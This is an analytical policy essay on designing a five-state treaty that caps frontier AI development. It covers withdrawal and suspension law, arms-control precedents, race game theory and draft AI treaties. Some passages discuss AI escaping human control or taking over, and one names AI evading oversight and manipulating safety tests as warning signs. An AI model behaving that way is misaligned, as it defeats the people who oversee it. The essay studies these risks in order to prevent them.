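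The result of a necessity plea would be hard to predict. After Argentina's financial collapse in 2001, foreign investors brought claims over much the same emergency measures, and arbitrators disagreed about whether necessity excused them. The five could avoid this uncertainty by expressly excluding the plea. States wrote humanitarian law for emergencies, so it already excludes the plea except where one of its rules explicitly provides for it, according to *Necessity defence*, a page by the International Committee of the Red Cross. A ceiling meant to hold when states feel most threatened needs similar treatment. The parties could still allow a specific emergency measure, such as a supervised training run in a shared facility.

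### The procedure for leaving on these grounds

A state that invokes changed circumstances or impossibility must follow Article 65, which requires the same notice and three-month wait as suspension after a breach. The notice must be in writing and explain what the state proposes to do and why. If nobody objects, the state may go ahead. If any party objects, the parties must try to settle the dispute through means such as negotiation, mediation, arbitration or a court.

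Parties to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties may be unable to take a dispute to court if negotiations fail. Under Article 66, any party to the dispute can start conciliation after twelve months without a solution. A commission then hears both sides and recommends a settlement, which they are free to reject. Only disputes about peremptory norms can go to the ICJ on one party's application. The United States has not ratified the Convention, and China made a reservation to Article 66 when it joined, so other states probably could not require either country even to enter conciliation.

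In 1963 some members of the International Law Commission wanted compulsory judgment by the ICJ, but others thought governments would not accept it. The Commission left the final step open, so if talks failed, each government would have to judge the matter for itself and do what good faith required. A government that believed a rival was six months from overtaking it would probably conclude that good faith allowed it to act.

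It is also unclear how much of this procedure binds states outside the Convention. In the Danube case, both sides agreed that Articles 65 to 67 generally reflect customary law, and the International Court of Justice found Hungary's six-day notice premature. A year later, in *Racke*, the European Court of Justice held that Article 65's specific requirements were not customary law. A general duty to consult in good faith would probably bind the United States, which is not a party to the Convention, but the three-month wait might not.

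These provisions of the Convention do not override any dispute procedure the parties have already accepted, so the five could write a stricter one. They could send every claim under Article 62 to an arbitral tribunal with a deadline of, say, ninety days. The claimant would have to respect the ceiling and admit inspectors until the tribunal ruled. The deadline would have to be short, because a state that expected to be overtaken before the ruling would have a strong reason not to wait for it.

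Article 68 lets a state revoke a notice under Article 65 at any time before it takes effect. Some governments worried that the other parties would already have begun to adjust, but the Commission thought it more important to encourage a state to change its mind. In an AI treaty, this rule would give the other four parties time to offer concessions. It would also let a state threaten to leave whenever it wanted something, so the five might limit how often a party could make the same claim.

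### Suspending a treaty that has no suspension clause

In two recent cases, governments suspended treaties that have no suspension clause. A party may suspend such a treaty if all the others consent, or on one of the Convention's other grounds, such as material breach or changed circumstances. Under Article 58, some of the parties may also suspend certain provisions among themselves, but only if this does not harm the other parties or defeat the treaty's purpose. If two of the five parties suspended the ceiling between themselves, they would harm the other three and defeat the treaty's purpose.

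New START, a 2010 treaty between Russia and the United States, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Either party could leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty but not leaving it. Finke notes that Russia accused the United States of failing to comply. Russia also cited American support for Ukraine and a changed security situation.

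The United States denied breaking the treaty and called the suspension legally invalid, arguing that Russia remained bound and was violating its duties. It began withholding its own data and notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, but said it would reverse these measures if Russia complied again. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired in February 2026. In the meantime, neither side could carry out the agreed checks on the other's warheads.

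An AI treaty could fail in the same way. If one of the five suspended inspections but promised to respect the ceiling, the other four would struggle to tell whether it was keeping its promise. They would have to rely on satellite images, electricity use and spies, and a secret training run might be over before they were sure. A treaty that bars withdrawal should therefore also bar parties from suspending inspections, even when they claim another state has broken the treaty.

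The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, is closer to a treaty that bars withdrawal. A party may leave on six months' notice, but if it is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which were not at war, gave notice in 2025 because they feared Russia. Ukraine was fighting Russia, which is not a party and uses such mines widely. If Ukraine had given notice, it would still have been bound until the war ended.

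In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the convention, saying that its situation had changed since Russia's invasion. Several other parties objected that the convention does not allow suspension and that its protection matters most in wartime.

The objectors had the better legal argument. The parties promised never to use these mines "under any circumstances", and a clause that keeps a state bound during an armed conflict shows that they foresaw wars. It is therefore hard to argue that the invasion was an unforeseen change under Article 62, even if Ukraine did not expect it when it joined. But many governments also sympathised with a country under attack from a neighbour that had never accepted the ban, so they could reject Ukraine's legal position without wanting to punish it.

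Ukraine's position resembles that of a state that has joined an AI treaty and fears a more advanced rival outside it. The legal bar did not stop Ukraine, but the government had to rely on a doubtful argument and faced objections from friendly states. Governments designing an AI treaty should expect that a party that believes its survival is at stake will look for similar arguments, and that other parties will be reluctant to respond harshly.

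### Whether one government can bind the next

In international law, one government can bind the next because the party to a treaty is the state. Hungary's communist government signed the Danube treaty in 1977. An elected government tried to end it in 1992, but the change of political system did not release Hungary from the treaty. Domestic law protects treaties less, and it also determines who may send the notice or order the suspension.

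Under the US constitution's treaty procedure, the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The constitution does not mention leaving one. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter gave a year's notice to end the American defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed congressional approval.

The Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of *Goldwater v. Carter* in December 1979 without deciding who was right. Four justices considered the dispute a political question for the president and Congress to resolve. Lewis Powell disagreed with them but thought the case premature, because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president. Only William Brennan would have ruled that Carter had the power to end this particular treaty, because it was tied to the president's power to recognise foreign governments.

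Presidents have continued to withdraw from treaties on their own. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. The Senate had approved joining the convention, but it did not vote on leaving. It is disputed whether a later president could rejoin under the original approval. If a new vote is necessary, one president can undo a commitment that takes a two-thirds Senate vote to restore.

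These presidents used exit clauses, which the five-state treaty would not have. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, recognised in its 2018 restatement of foreign relations law that a president may end treaty commitments where the treaty or international law allows it. Neither would allow a president to renounce the AI ceiling despite the ban on withdrawal, so the president could not rely on what earlier presidents did. Opponents would have a stronger case than Goldwater had, but courts might still refuse to decide it.

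Since December 2023, a US statute has barred the president from suspending or leaving the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act allowing it. The statute also bars funding for an unauthorised withdrawal. A similar statute for an AI treaty would address Powell's objection, because Congress would already have taken a position. But the executive branch might not accept it. In 2020 the Justice Department argued that Congress could not even make the president wait 120 days before leaving the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed surveillance flights. A later Congress could also repeal the statute.

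Congress can override a treaty in US law by passing a conflicting statute. Treaties with China in 1868 and 1880 had protected the right of certain Chinese labourers to travel to and from the United States. In 1888 Congress barred Chinese labourers who had left the country from returning. Chae Chan Ping, who had lived in San Francisco for about twelve years, was at sea with a valid return certificate when the law changed, and officials refused to let him land. The Supreme Court accepted that the statute contravened the treaties but upheld it, because the more recent of a treaty and a statute prevails. The United States remained bound under international law by its promises to China.

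The British Parliament can also legislate against a treaty, and so can Germany's, as the German Constitutional Court confirmed in 2015. But in France and the Netherlands, treaties rank above ordinary statutes. If one of the five had such a rule and its courts could apply the ceiling directly, a company would find it harder to get a later parliament to authorise a prohibited run.

China's constitution gives the power to ratify and abrogate treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body. The president can formally abrogate a treaty only on the committee's decision, which is a stronger formal check than the American system offers. But the Communist Party's leaders control both the president and the legislature, so this requirement would probably not delay a decision they had already made.

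A bigger concern is China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023, which provides that carrying out treaties must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests. If the Chinese government came to see the ceiling as a national security threat, it could cite this law to justify ignoring the ceiling. American officials could make a similar argument from the president's constitutional duty to protect the country.

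Neither argument would work internationally. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention forbids a party to cite its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Article 46 makes an exception for a state that joined in breach of its own rules on making treaties, but only if the breach was obvious to other states and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A later American president might claim, for example, that the AI treaty needed a Senate vote and never got one. The claim would be weak if the United States had joined with the approval of both houses of Congress, a common alternative. The other four could avoid the argument by insisting on a Senate vote at the start.

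The American death penalty cases show how little this rule may achieve in practice. In 2004 the ICJ found that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans facing execution, mostly because the authorities had not told them they could contact their consulate, and ordered a review of their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that the judgment was not enforceable domestic law and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. Texas executed José Medellín that August, despite a new ICJ order to prevent it. The ICJ ruled the following January that the United States had broken its obligations.

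The five could reduce this risk by requiring each party to enact the ceiling in its own law, with penalties for companies and officials, before the treaty comes into force. Congress would then have settled whether American courts could enforce the ceiling, the question on which Medellín lost his case. A later legislature could repeal the law, but it would normally have to debate the repeal in public, which would warn the other parties. Officials who quietly stopped enforcing the law would give no such warning, so the inspectors would need access to the data centres as well as to the statutes.

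## Whether AI restraint should depend on what other states do

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention would let the other four states suspend the ceiling after one state's breach, but the five could agree that the ceiling would bind each of them whatever the others do. That promise would be more demanding than a ban on withdrawal, because a state would have to stay under the ceiling even while a rival exceeded it and gained an advantage.

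The argument for such a promise has four steps:

1. An AI system that nobody can control would harm every state, whichever one built it.
2. A single developer is enough to build such a system.
3. If a rival is racing, a state does not make itself safer by racing too. It adds another source of the same danger.
4. A rival's breach is therefore no reason to stop complying, and the duty should survive it.

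### Objections to the premises

How widely the harm would spread depends on what kind of AI escapes. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes three outcomes that people imagine when AI systems build ever better successors. The resulting AI might be a stronger version of today's, able to break into computer systems far more easily but do little outside them. It might run factories and robots by itself, or it might act on ideas that humans cannot follow. A system confined to computer networks would hurt countries unequally, so a state with good defences might accept the risk. Conitzer is not sure how anyone could show which outcome to expect.

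One developer's mistake might also not be fatal if AI systems controlled by other states could contain an AI that escaped. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, instead assumes that the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could defeat any later one or stop anyone from building another.

If that assumption is right, a careless developer is more dangerous, but a careful state also has its best reason to race. Suppose American officials think that an American system has a 10% chance of escaping control and a Chinese one 40%. If the United States stays out of the race, it faces a 40% risk by their estimates. If it joins with an even chance of winning, it faces 25%. But the argument holds only if the officials are right about their own engineers, and officials in Beijing can make the same calculation with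 the countries swapped. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also argues that a race gives states an incentive to move resources from research on control to research on capabilities, which would raise both percentages.

### Being dominated and suffering the catastrophe anyway

The most serious objection to having the duty survive a breach is that a state that restrains alone may fall under a rival's domination, and the rival's system may then escape control anyway. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the LessWrong post, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but he thinks building an advanced AI and "firing" it are the same act. If so, a state that had held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

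Katzke and Futerman favour mutual restraint, but they show how a government might decide against it. In their example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military supremacy. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%.

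The example depends heavily on treating domination as no better than extinction. Suppose Washington thought that domination was a fifth as bad, and that a Chinese system was as likely as its own to escape control. On a scale where extinction counts as 100, the expected harm would be 10 from going ahead and 5.6 from stopping.

The domination might also be incomplete. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI could give one country a lasting ability to impose its will, because that country would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation to a level it could bear. A nuclear-armed state that fell behind might lose wealth and influence but keep its independence. This should reassure the United States and China more than countries without nuclear weapons.

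The leading state could promise not to threaten anyone's survival, but Patell and Guest explain why its rivals might not believe it. Once that state had overwhelming power, it could gain enormously from breaking the promise, and its leaders or their aims might change. A state that restrains itself therefore can't count on the winner's goodwill.

Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system able to overpower every military would probably come from very rapid progress, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. A government that expects AI to determine who dominates the world therefore also has reason to raise its estimate of the risk of losing control of AI.

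### A two-state illustration

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how the case for restraint changes with the level of risk. It is not an estimate of the real risk.

Two states each choose to race or show restraint. Each state that races causes a catastrophe with probability p, independently of the other. If a catastrophe occurs, both states lose 100. If none occurs, a state that raced alone gains 20 and the other loses 20. If both raced, these gains and losses cancel on average. If both show restraint, each gets 0.

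If the rival restrains, a state that races gains 20 with probability 1 − p and loses 100 with probability p, so its expected gain is 20(1 − p) − 100p, or 20 − 120p. When p is above 1/6, this is less than the 0 it gets from restraint.

If the rival races and its system causes a catastrophe, the state's own choice makes no difference, so the state need only consider the case where the rival's system stays safe. In that case, holding back has a payoff of −20 and racing has an expected payoff of −100p, so holding back is better if p is above 1/5. The threshold is the same when the rival's catastrophes are included, which makes the expected payoffs −20 − 80p for holding back and −100(2p − p²) for racing.

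| What a state expects if | p = 10% | p = 18% | p = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival restrains | +8 | −1.6 | −10 |
| It restrains and the rival races | −28 | −34.4 | −40 |
| Both race | −19 | −32.8 | −43.8 |

Below 1/6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Between 1/6 and 1/5, they are in a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each restrains itself only if it expects the other to. Above 1/5, each restrains itself whatever the other does.

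Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, maintains that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. In this model, her claim holds only for a narrow middle range of risk. Below that range, such confidence isn't enough to make restraint rational, and above it, restraint is rational even without that confidence.

The thresholds depend on how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing the race. If S is what a state gains by winning and loses by losing, and C is the harm from a catastrophe, the thresholds are S/(S + C) and S/C. The LessWrong post uses the rule behind the lower threshold, S/(S + C). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, an agreement becomes feasible at a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the two are equal, the risk must exceed 50%, which is roughly the threshold Ash gives.

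How worried governments would have to be therefore depends partly on their values. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. If each racing state carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, mutual restraint would be stable only if catastrophe were more than 19 times as bad as losing the race, and a state would restrain itself alone only if it were more than 20 times as bad. Many people would accept those ratios for extinction, but a government thinking mainly about the next few years might not.

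### What a binding duty adds at each level of risk

At a 10% risk, both states gain if they can bind themselves, since each has a payoff of 0 under mutual restraint and -19 in a race. But each would gain 8 by cheating while its rival complied. A non-withdrawable duty prevents lawful withdrawal but doesn't remove this incentive to cheat, so the states would also need penalties that reduce a violator's payoff by more than 8.

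An unconditional duty is a poor design at this level. If the rival races, a state that keeps its promise expects −28 instead of the −19 it would expect if it raced too. Worse, if a state promises to comply whatever happens, its rival knows it can cheat and get 8. If the duty lapses on breach, a rival that cheats has to expect a race and −19. This threat is credible because a state facing a racing rival would prefer to race.

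The threat works only if the other state can respond in time. At a 10% risk, the threat outweighs the gain from cheating if there is more than about a 30% chance that the other state will notice the breach and catch up before the cheating state has won. Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion with different assumptions. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as continued cooperation, and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, cooperation is stable unless the first state to cheat has about a 74% chance of winning. They count being dominated as equal to catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic and makes cheating look somewhat less tempting than it might be.

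Frontier AI differs from trade or fishing, where a state that cheats this year can expect punishment next year. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat the arrival of AI that can replace people at most mental work as a one-time event that ends the repeated game. Repeated dealings can still sustain cooperation if that event is unlikely in any given year and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Both conditions become harder to meet as the technology gets closer.

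At an 18% risk, a non-withdrawable duty mainly provides assurance. Each state wants to restrain itself if the other does, so it needs to know that the other won't leave. One state's unconditional promise can be enough. If Washington could convincingly bind itself to restraint, Beijing would do better to restrain itself too, since its expected payoff from racing alone would be −1.6. Keeping the promise even if Beijing raced anyway would lower Washington's payoff by less than 2.

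At 25%, neither state wants to race, even in reply to a breach. No well-informed government would want to use a right to suspend the ceiling, so threatening to use it would deter nobody. The binding duty protects against a later government that underestimates the danger or gives in to a company. Even with this duty, a state whose rival races still expects −40, but it would do worse by racing too.

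### When the states disagree about the danger

The two governments may disagree about p, the risk of catastrophe, although Abraham and colleagues assume they agree. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 25% and Beijing at 10%. Washington will restrain itself whatever Beijing does. If Beijing knows this, it will race, because it expects to gain 8. The more worried government then falls behind and still faces what it considers a 25% chance of catastrophe.

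An unconditional promise by Washington would do nothing to prevent this. If Washington could commit itself in advance to race in reply, Beijing would compare 0 with −19 and restrain itself. By its own estimate, Washington would lose slightly less than 4 if it had to carry out the threat. This is a real argument for making even a worried state's duty conditional. But the threat would be very risky, because if Beijing doubted or missed it, Washington would have to start a project that it thought had a one-in-four chance of ending in disaster.

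A bargain would be safer. Beijing would lose 8 by showing restraint and Washington would gain 40, so any concession worth between 8 and 40 would leave each better off by its own estimate. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that a state that is behind could offer the leader concessions in exchange for joining a treaty. Such concessions would also give every government a reason to understate its worries.

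In the middle range, a state's beliefs about its rival's beliefs can matter as much as its own. If both put the risk at 18% but each thinks the other puts it at 10%, each will expect the other to race and so will race too. Joint research on the danger might prevent this at little cost. It could also backfire by showing that one side's estimate really is low.

States' estimates of the risk will also change over time. If two states both put it at 25% when they join, neither will see a need for a right to leave, but one that later lowers its estimate to 10% will want that right. A ban on withdrawal therefore matters most after a state has lowered its estimate, and it is harmful if the state had good reason to do so.

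### What changes if the assumptions change

The 1/5 threshold depends on the two risks being independent. Conitzer compares two simple games. In one, the risks add up, so a second racing state adds as much danger as the first. If the risk is high enough, neither state wants to race, whatever the other does. In the other game, systems of this kind either always cause a disaster or never do, and nobody knows which, so a second racing state adds no danger.

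He illustrates the shared risk with two tenants renting a house that may be built of extremely flammable materials. If it is, one tenant's candles will burn down the whole house, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. Neither would light candles if the other did not.

With a shared risk, the two-state model has no upper threshold. If the rival races and its system proves safe, the state's own system will be safe too, so racing adds no danger, while holding back still lowers its payoff by 20. Each state therefore restrains only if the other does, however high p rises, short of certainty. A state has reason to restrain alone only if the added risk, the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe when the rival's does not, exceeds 1/5. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two games. The added risk would then be lower than p, and the case for restraining alone would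 be weaker than the simple model suggests.

This assumption also explains much of the disagreement among published models. Abraham and colleagues assign both countries the same loss whether one or both accelerate, so in their one-round game restraint is never a state's best reply to a rival that accelerates. In the LessWrong post, only the winner's system matters, and the game is a stag hunt when risk is high. Its author accepts in a comment that restraint could become the only stable outcome if a loser's system could also cause disaster. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds accumulating risks to a model of the race, which could create conditions for cooperation.

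*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, models how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of a safe win, before a state pauses. It assumes that a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, its formulas put the threshold at about 1.6 times the benefit if the rival pauses and about 8.9 times if it races. If the states are twice as uncertain about the technology, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 times.

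Roussel and colleagues also find what they call "subversion", in which a state that is well ahead can afford to pause, but the state behind races because it sees its only chance to overtake. This matters for a treaty between the United States and China, because the country that is behind may be more tempted to break it. However, their model makes restraint more attractive than a ban would, because a state that pauses can still win. A pause in the model is therefore closer to slow, safe development than to stopping. One co-author is Aguirre, whose institute campaigns against superintelligence.

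The two-state model also leaves out the benefits a safe system would bring everyone. In Conitzer's version, each state benefits from its own AI even if its rival has one, so if the risk is low enough, both prefer that both go ahead. A permanent duty of restraint would then deprive them of cures and wealth for little extra safety. Any unconditional duty therefore needs a way to end once the danger has passed.

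### Disarmament or human rights

The legal question is whether AI restraint is an interdependent obligation, like a disarmament duty, or an integral one, like the duty not to torture. AI restraint resembles disarmament in that another state's training run gives a government a reason to start its own, because it may otherwise fall behind, whereas another state's torture gives it no reason to torture anyone.

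AI restraint resembles respect for human rights in who benefits from it. If two states race and each runs an independent 25% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe is about 44%. If one holds back, the chance falls to 25% for everyone, including that state's own citizens. A country with no frontier developer, such as Brazil or Kenya, would benefit from that restraint even though the other state was in breach. By contrast, Britain's compliance with its battleship limit did little for countries outside the naval balance.

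Disarmament treaties also differ less from human rights treaties than is usually claimed, because some disarmament duties appear not to depend on what other states do. Under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states gave up the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, but many reserved the right to reply in kind. Under the stricter Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, parties promise never "in any circumstances" to develop or stockpile biological weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a right to match another party's breach.

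The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union later joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly built up an enormous programme. The United States accused it of violations in the 1980s but did not restart its own programme. A great power can therefore restrain itself even when its rival does not, but this was an easy case. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and saw little military use for biological ones, so it lost little by holding back. A state that held back on frontier AI could expect to lose far more.

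Ordinary compute limits therefore fit best with disarmament. A state that trains a model slightly above the ceiling may gain an advantage while adding only a little danger, so its rivals need to be able to respond. A ban on systems that nobody can control is closer to a human rights duty, provided that each additional project adds danger. The comparison is imperfect because a state that is alone in obeying the ban may suffer a disadvantage that a state that refrains from torture does not.

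### An unconditional core and conditional limits

A treaty could make its core duty unconditional but let parties relax a separate compute ceiling after another party commits a serious breach. The core duty might read: "No Party shall develop an AI system that it cannot reliably control. This duty applies whatever any other Party does, and no Party may suspend it."

*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes several proposals that already have tiers. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve models above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and ban any above 2.5 × 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit development that poses an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. The review calls such bans unconditional because nobody could get an exemption, but that does not settle whether they would still bind the other parties after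 one party breaks them.

A numerical limit alone would soon be out of date, since leading developers had already trained models above Bilge's upper limit by 2025. But "cannot reliably control" is a matter of judgement, and every government will say that it controls its own systems. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at a meeting of the safety organisation FAR.AI to list the conditions under which AI systems should build their own successors. Its members listed many, from better cybersecurity to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that they had fundamentally different scenarios in mind.

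Negotiators could make more progress by naming specific conduct. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, lists dangers that neither the United States nor China would want, such as losing control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the development of their successors or evade oversight. She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, including rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself and increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests, and that specified work slow or stop when those signs appear. Her proposal is for a mutual arrangement, but the same signs could also trigger a duty that binds a state whatever the other does.

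The five would also need to decide who judges a disputed project. A state that put the risk at 10% would insist that its training run fell under the conditional ceiling, while a state that put it at 25% would insist that the same run broke the core. If each judged for itself, the core would bind only governments that already thought the risk was high. The treaty could require a project to stop when the agreed signs appear and let it restart only with the consent of, say, four of the five. The same vote could end the ban once there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", in the words of a 2025 statement that Roussel and colleagues quote.

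The conditional ceiling should not disappear after a single breach. Aarne and Petrie warn that states in a treaty that only verifies compliance would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could use for forbidden work at once if the treaty collapsed. The other four states could instead raise the ceiling in steps, only as far as needed to match the violator and never to allow work that the core forbids. Aarne and Petrie also describe chips that would switch to stricter rules if states could not agree on new ones, which is the reverse of what Article 60 allows.

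The objection from domination still stands. If one of the five built a forbidden system and it worked, that state would dominate the four that had kept their promise. The four could respond without building their own, for example by cutting off the violator's chip supply, but a government that saw only a small risk in the technology would probably break the core as well. The core should therefore forbid only work that all five consider extremely dangerous when they sign, and it should also bar them from suspending inspections.

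## Exit clauses in draft AI treaties and their effect on who joins

Four published proposals for treaties on frontier AI differ widely in how a party could leave, but none expressly forbids withdrawal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete draft treaty that bans AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the same ceiling and also restricts research. Finke recommends terms for ending a compute ceiling and for leaving it early. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a list of provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would allow training above a threshold unless government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

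| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Ban above 10^24 operations | Ban above 10^24, monitoring above 10^22 | A compute ceiling, level left open | Audits above a threshold, pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| Duration | Not stated | Unlimited | Five years, extendable by two | Not stated |
| Ground for leaving | Supreme interests in jeopardy | Supreme interests in jeopardy | Extraordinary events | Not stated |
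| Notice | Six months | Twelve months | Four months | Not stated |
| Duties on leaving | Explain the reasons | Give up or disable AI chips and chip-making equipment | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who can relax the limit | A future international agency | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The parties, on conditions a new organisation proposes | AI safety institutes |

Under Miotti's draft, a state can leave six months after notifying the UN Secretary-General and explaining which events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it keeps all its chips. Staying in would be more demanding, because the draft also bans possessing and using models above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took four to five times the permitted number of operations. A state that joined would therefore have to remove models that its companies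 already use.

The MIRI draft lets existing models keep running but imposes far heavier duties on a state that leaves. During the twelve months' notice, the departing state must help the other parties ensure that it cannot build dangerous systems afterwards. It must hand over or permanently disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The other parties could still act against it if it later tried to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. To leave on these terms, the United States would have to dismantle most of its AI industry, whereas it could keep using its chips under supervision if it stayed.

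However, the MIRI draft does not delay withdrawal until this work is finished. A state that gave notice and then obstructed the inspectors would break the treaty, but its membership would still end after twelve months. The other parties could argue that the state still owed them the chips, but the chips would remain in its possession.

The Executive Council must also approve where the chips go, and it needs consensus to amend the treaty or order a surprise inspection. If it also needed consensus to approve a storage site, an American government withdrawing from the treaty could block every proposal for storing American chips. The version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the treaty's agency.

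Finke's five-year term matters more than the exit clause. While the treaty is in force, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the ceiling. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Since an extension requires agreement, a party that wanted to be free of the treaty after five years could refuse to extend it. Finke suggests that a smaller group of parties might be able to approve the move to the next phase, which would remove that veto.

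The Conditional AI Safety Treaty does not mention withdrawal, but this is little evidence of what its authors want, because they published recommendations and not a treaty text. If governments adopted the recommendations as they stand, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would apply and a party would normally have no right to leave. Parties might also have less reason to leave, since the treaty would stop only projects that failed a safety review.

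### How governments have used exit clauses

Miotti's draft treaty and the one by Scher and colleagues at MIRI both use the supreme-interests clause from arms control. The clause lets a state withdraw only if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the state decides for itself whether this has happened. Other parties may find its reasons unconvincing and still have trouble showing that it had no right to leave. They can more easily hold it to the notice period and, if the treaty requires one, a written explanation. Of the two drafts, only Miotti's requires an explanation.

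The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It gave six months' notice in December 2001, citing other states and groups seeking weapons of mass destruction. Russia, the other party, had done nothing to provoke the withdrawal. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defence against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", as Finke records. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, a 1993 agreement on nuclear missiles that had never come into force.

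The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had a similar clause. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 over Russia's alleged breach, but President Trump had also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile the treaty would have prohibited. It could prepare the test during the notice period because it had suspended its obligations when it gave notice. In 2025 Russia abandoned its self-declared moratorium on deploying such missiles. Scher and colleagues write that Russia announced that year that it would no longer abide by the treaty, but the treaty had ended in 2019.

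An AI treaty that let a departing state prepare during its notice period would give the remaining parties much less warning than the length of that period suggests. The state could spend a year collecting chips, building data centres and preparing training data, then start the prohibited training run the day after it withdrew. The MIRI draft's duty to give up chips is meant to prevent this. A less severe treaty could freeze the departing state's stock of chips and allow extra inspections until the notice period ends.

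In March 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice of withdrawal that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The other parties have never agreed on whether this was valid. Miotti's draft does not rule out the same manoeuvre, but an added sentence could, by providing that the full notice period starts again whenever a state suspends or revokes its notice.

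Five states gave notice of withdrawal from the landmine convention in 2025 because they feared Russia, and they became the first to leave it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left that December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The convention has no supreme-interests test, so they only had to explain their reasons fully.

The five neighbours that withdrew were responding more to the same danger than to one another, and Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Their withdrawals therefore differed from the chain reaction that Scher and colleagues fear, in which one country leaves an AI treaty and others follow. A state's departure from an AI ceiling would be more likely to make others leave, because that state might itself become the danger they were responding to.

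### How each notice period was chosen

Miotti does not explain why the draft treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal. The clause closely follows the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, although Finke's summary of that treaty gives six. The Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties required six months.

Scher and colleagues compared the withdrawal notice periods in two earlier treaties, ninety days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and one year in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. They chose twelve months for their draft AI treaty to give the departing state and the inspectors ample time to deal with the chips.

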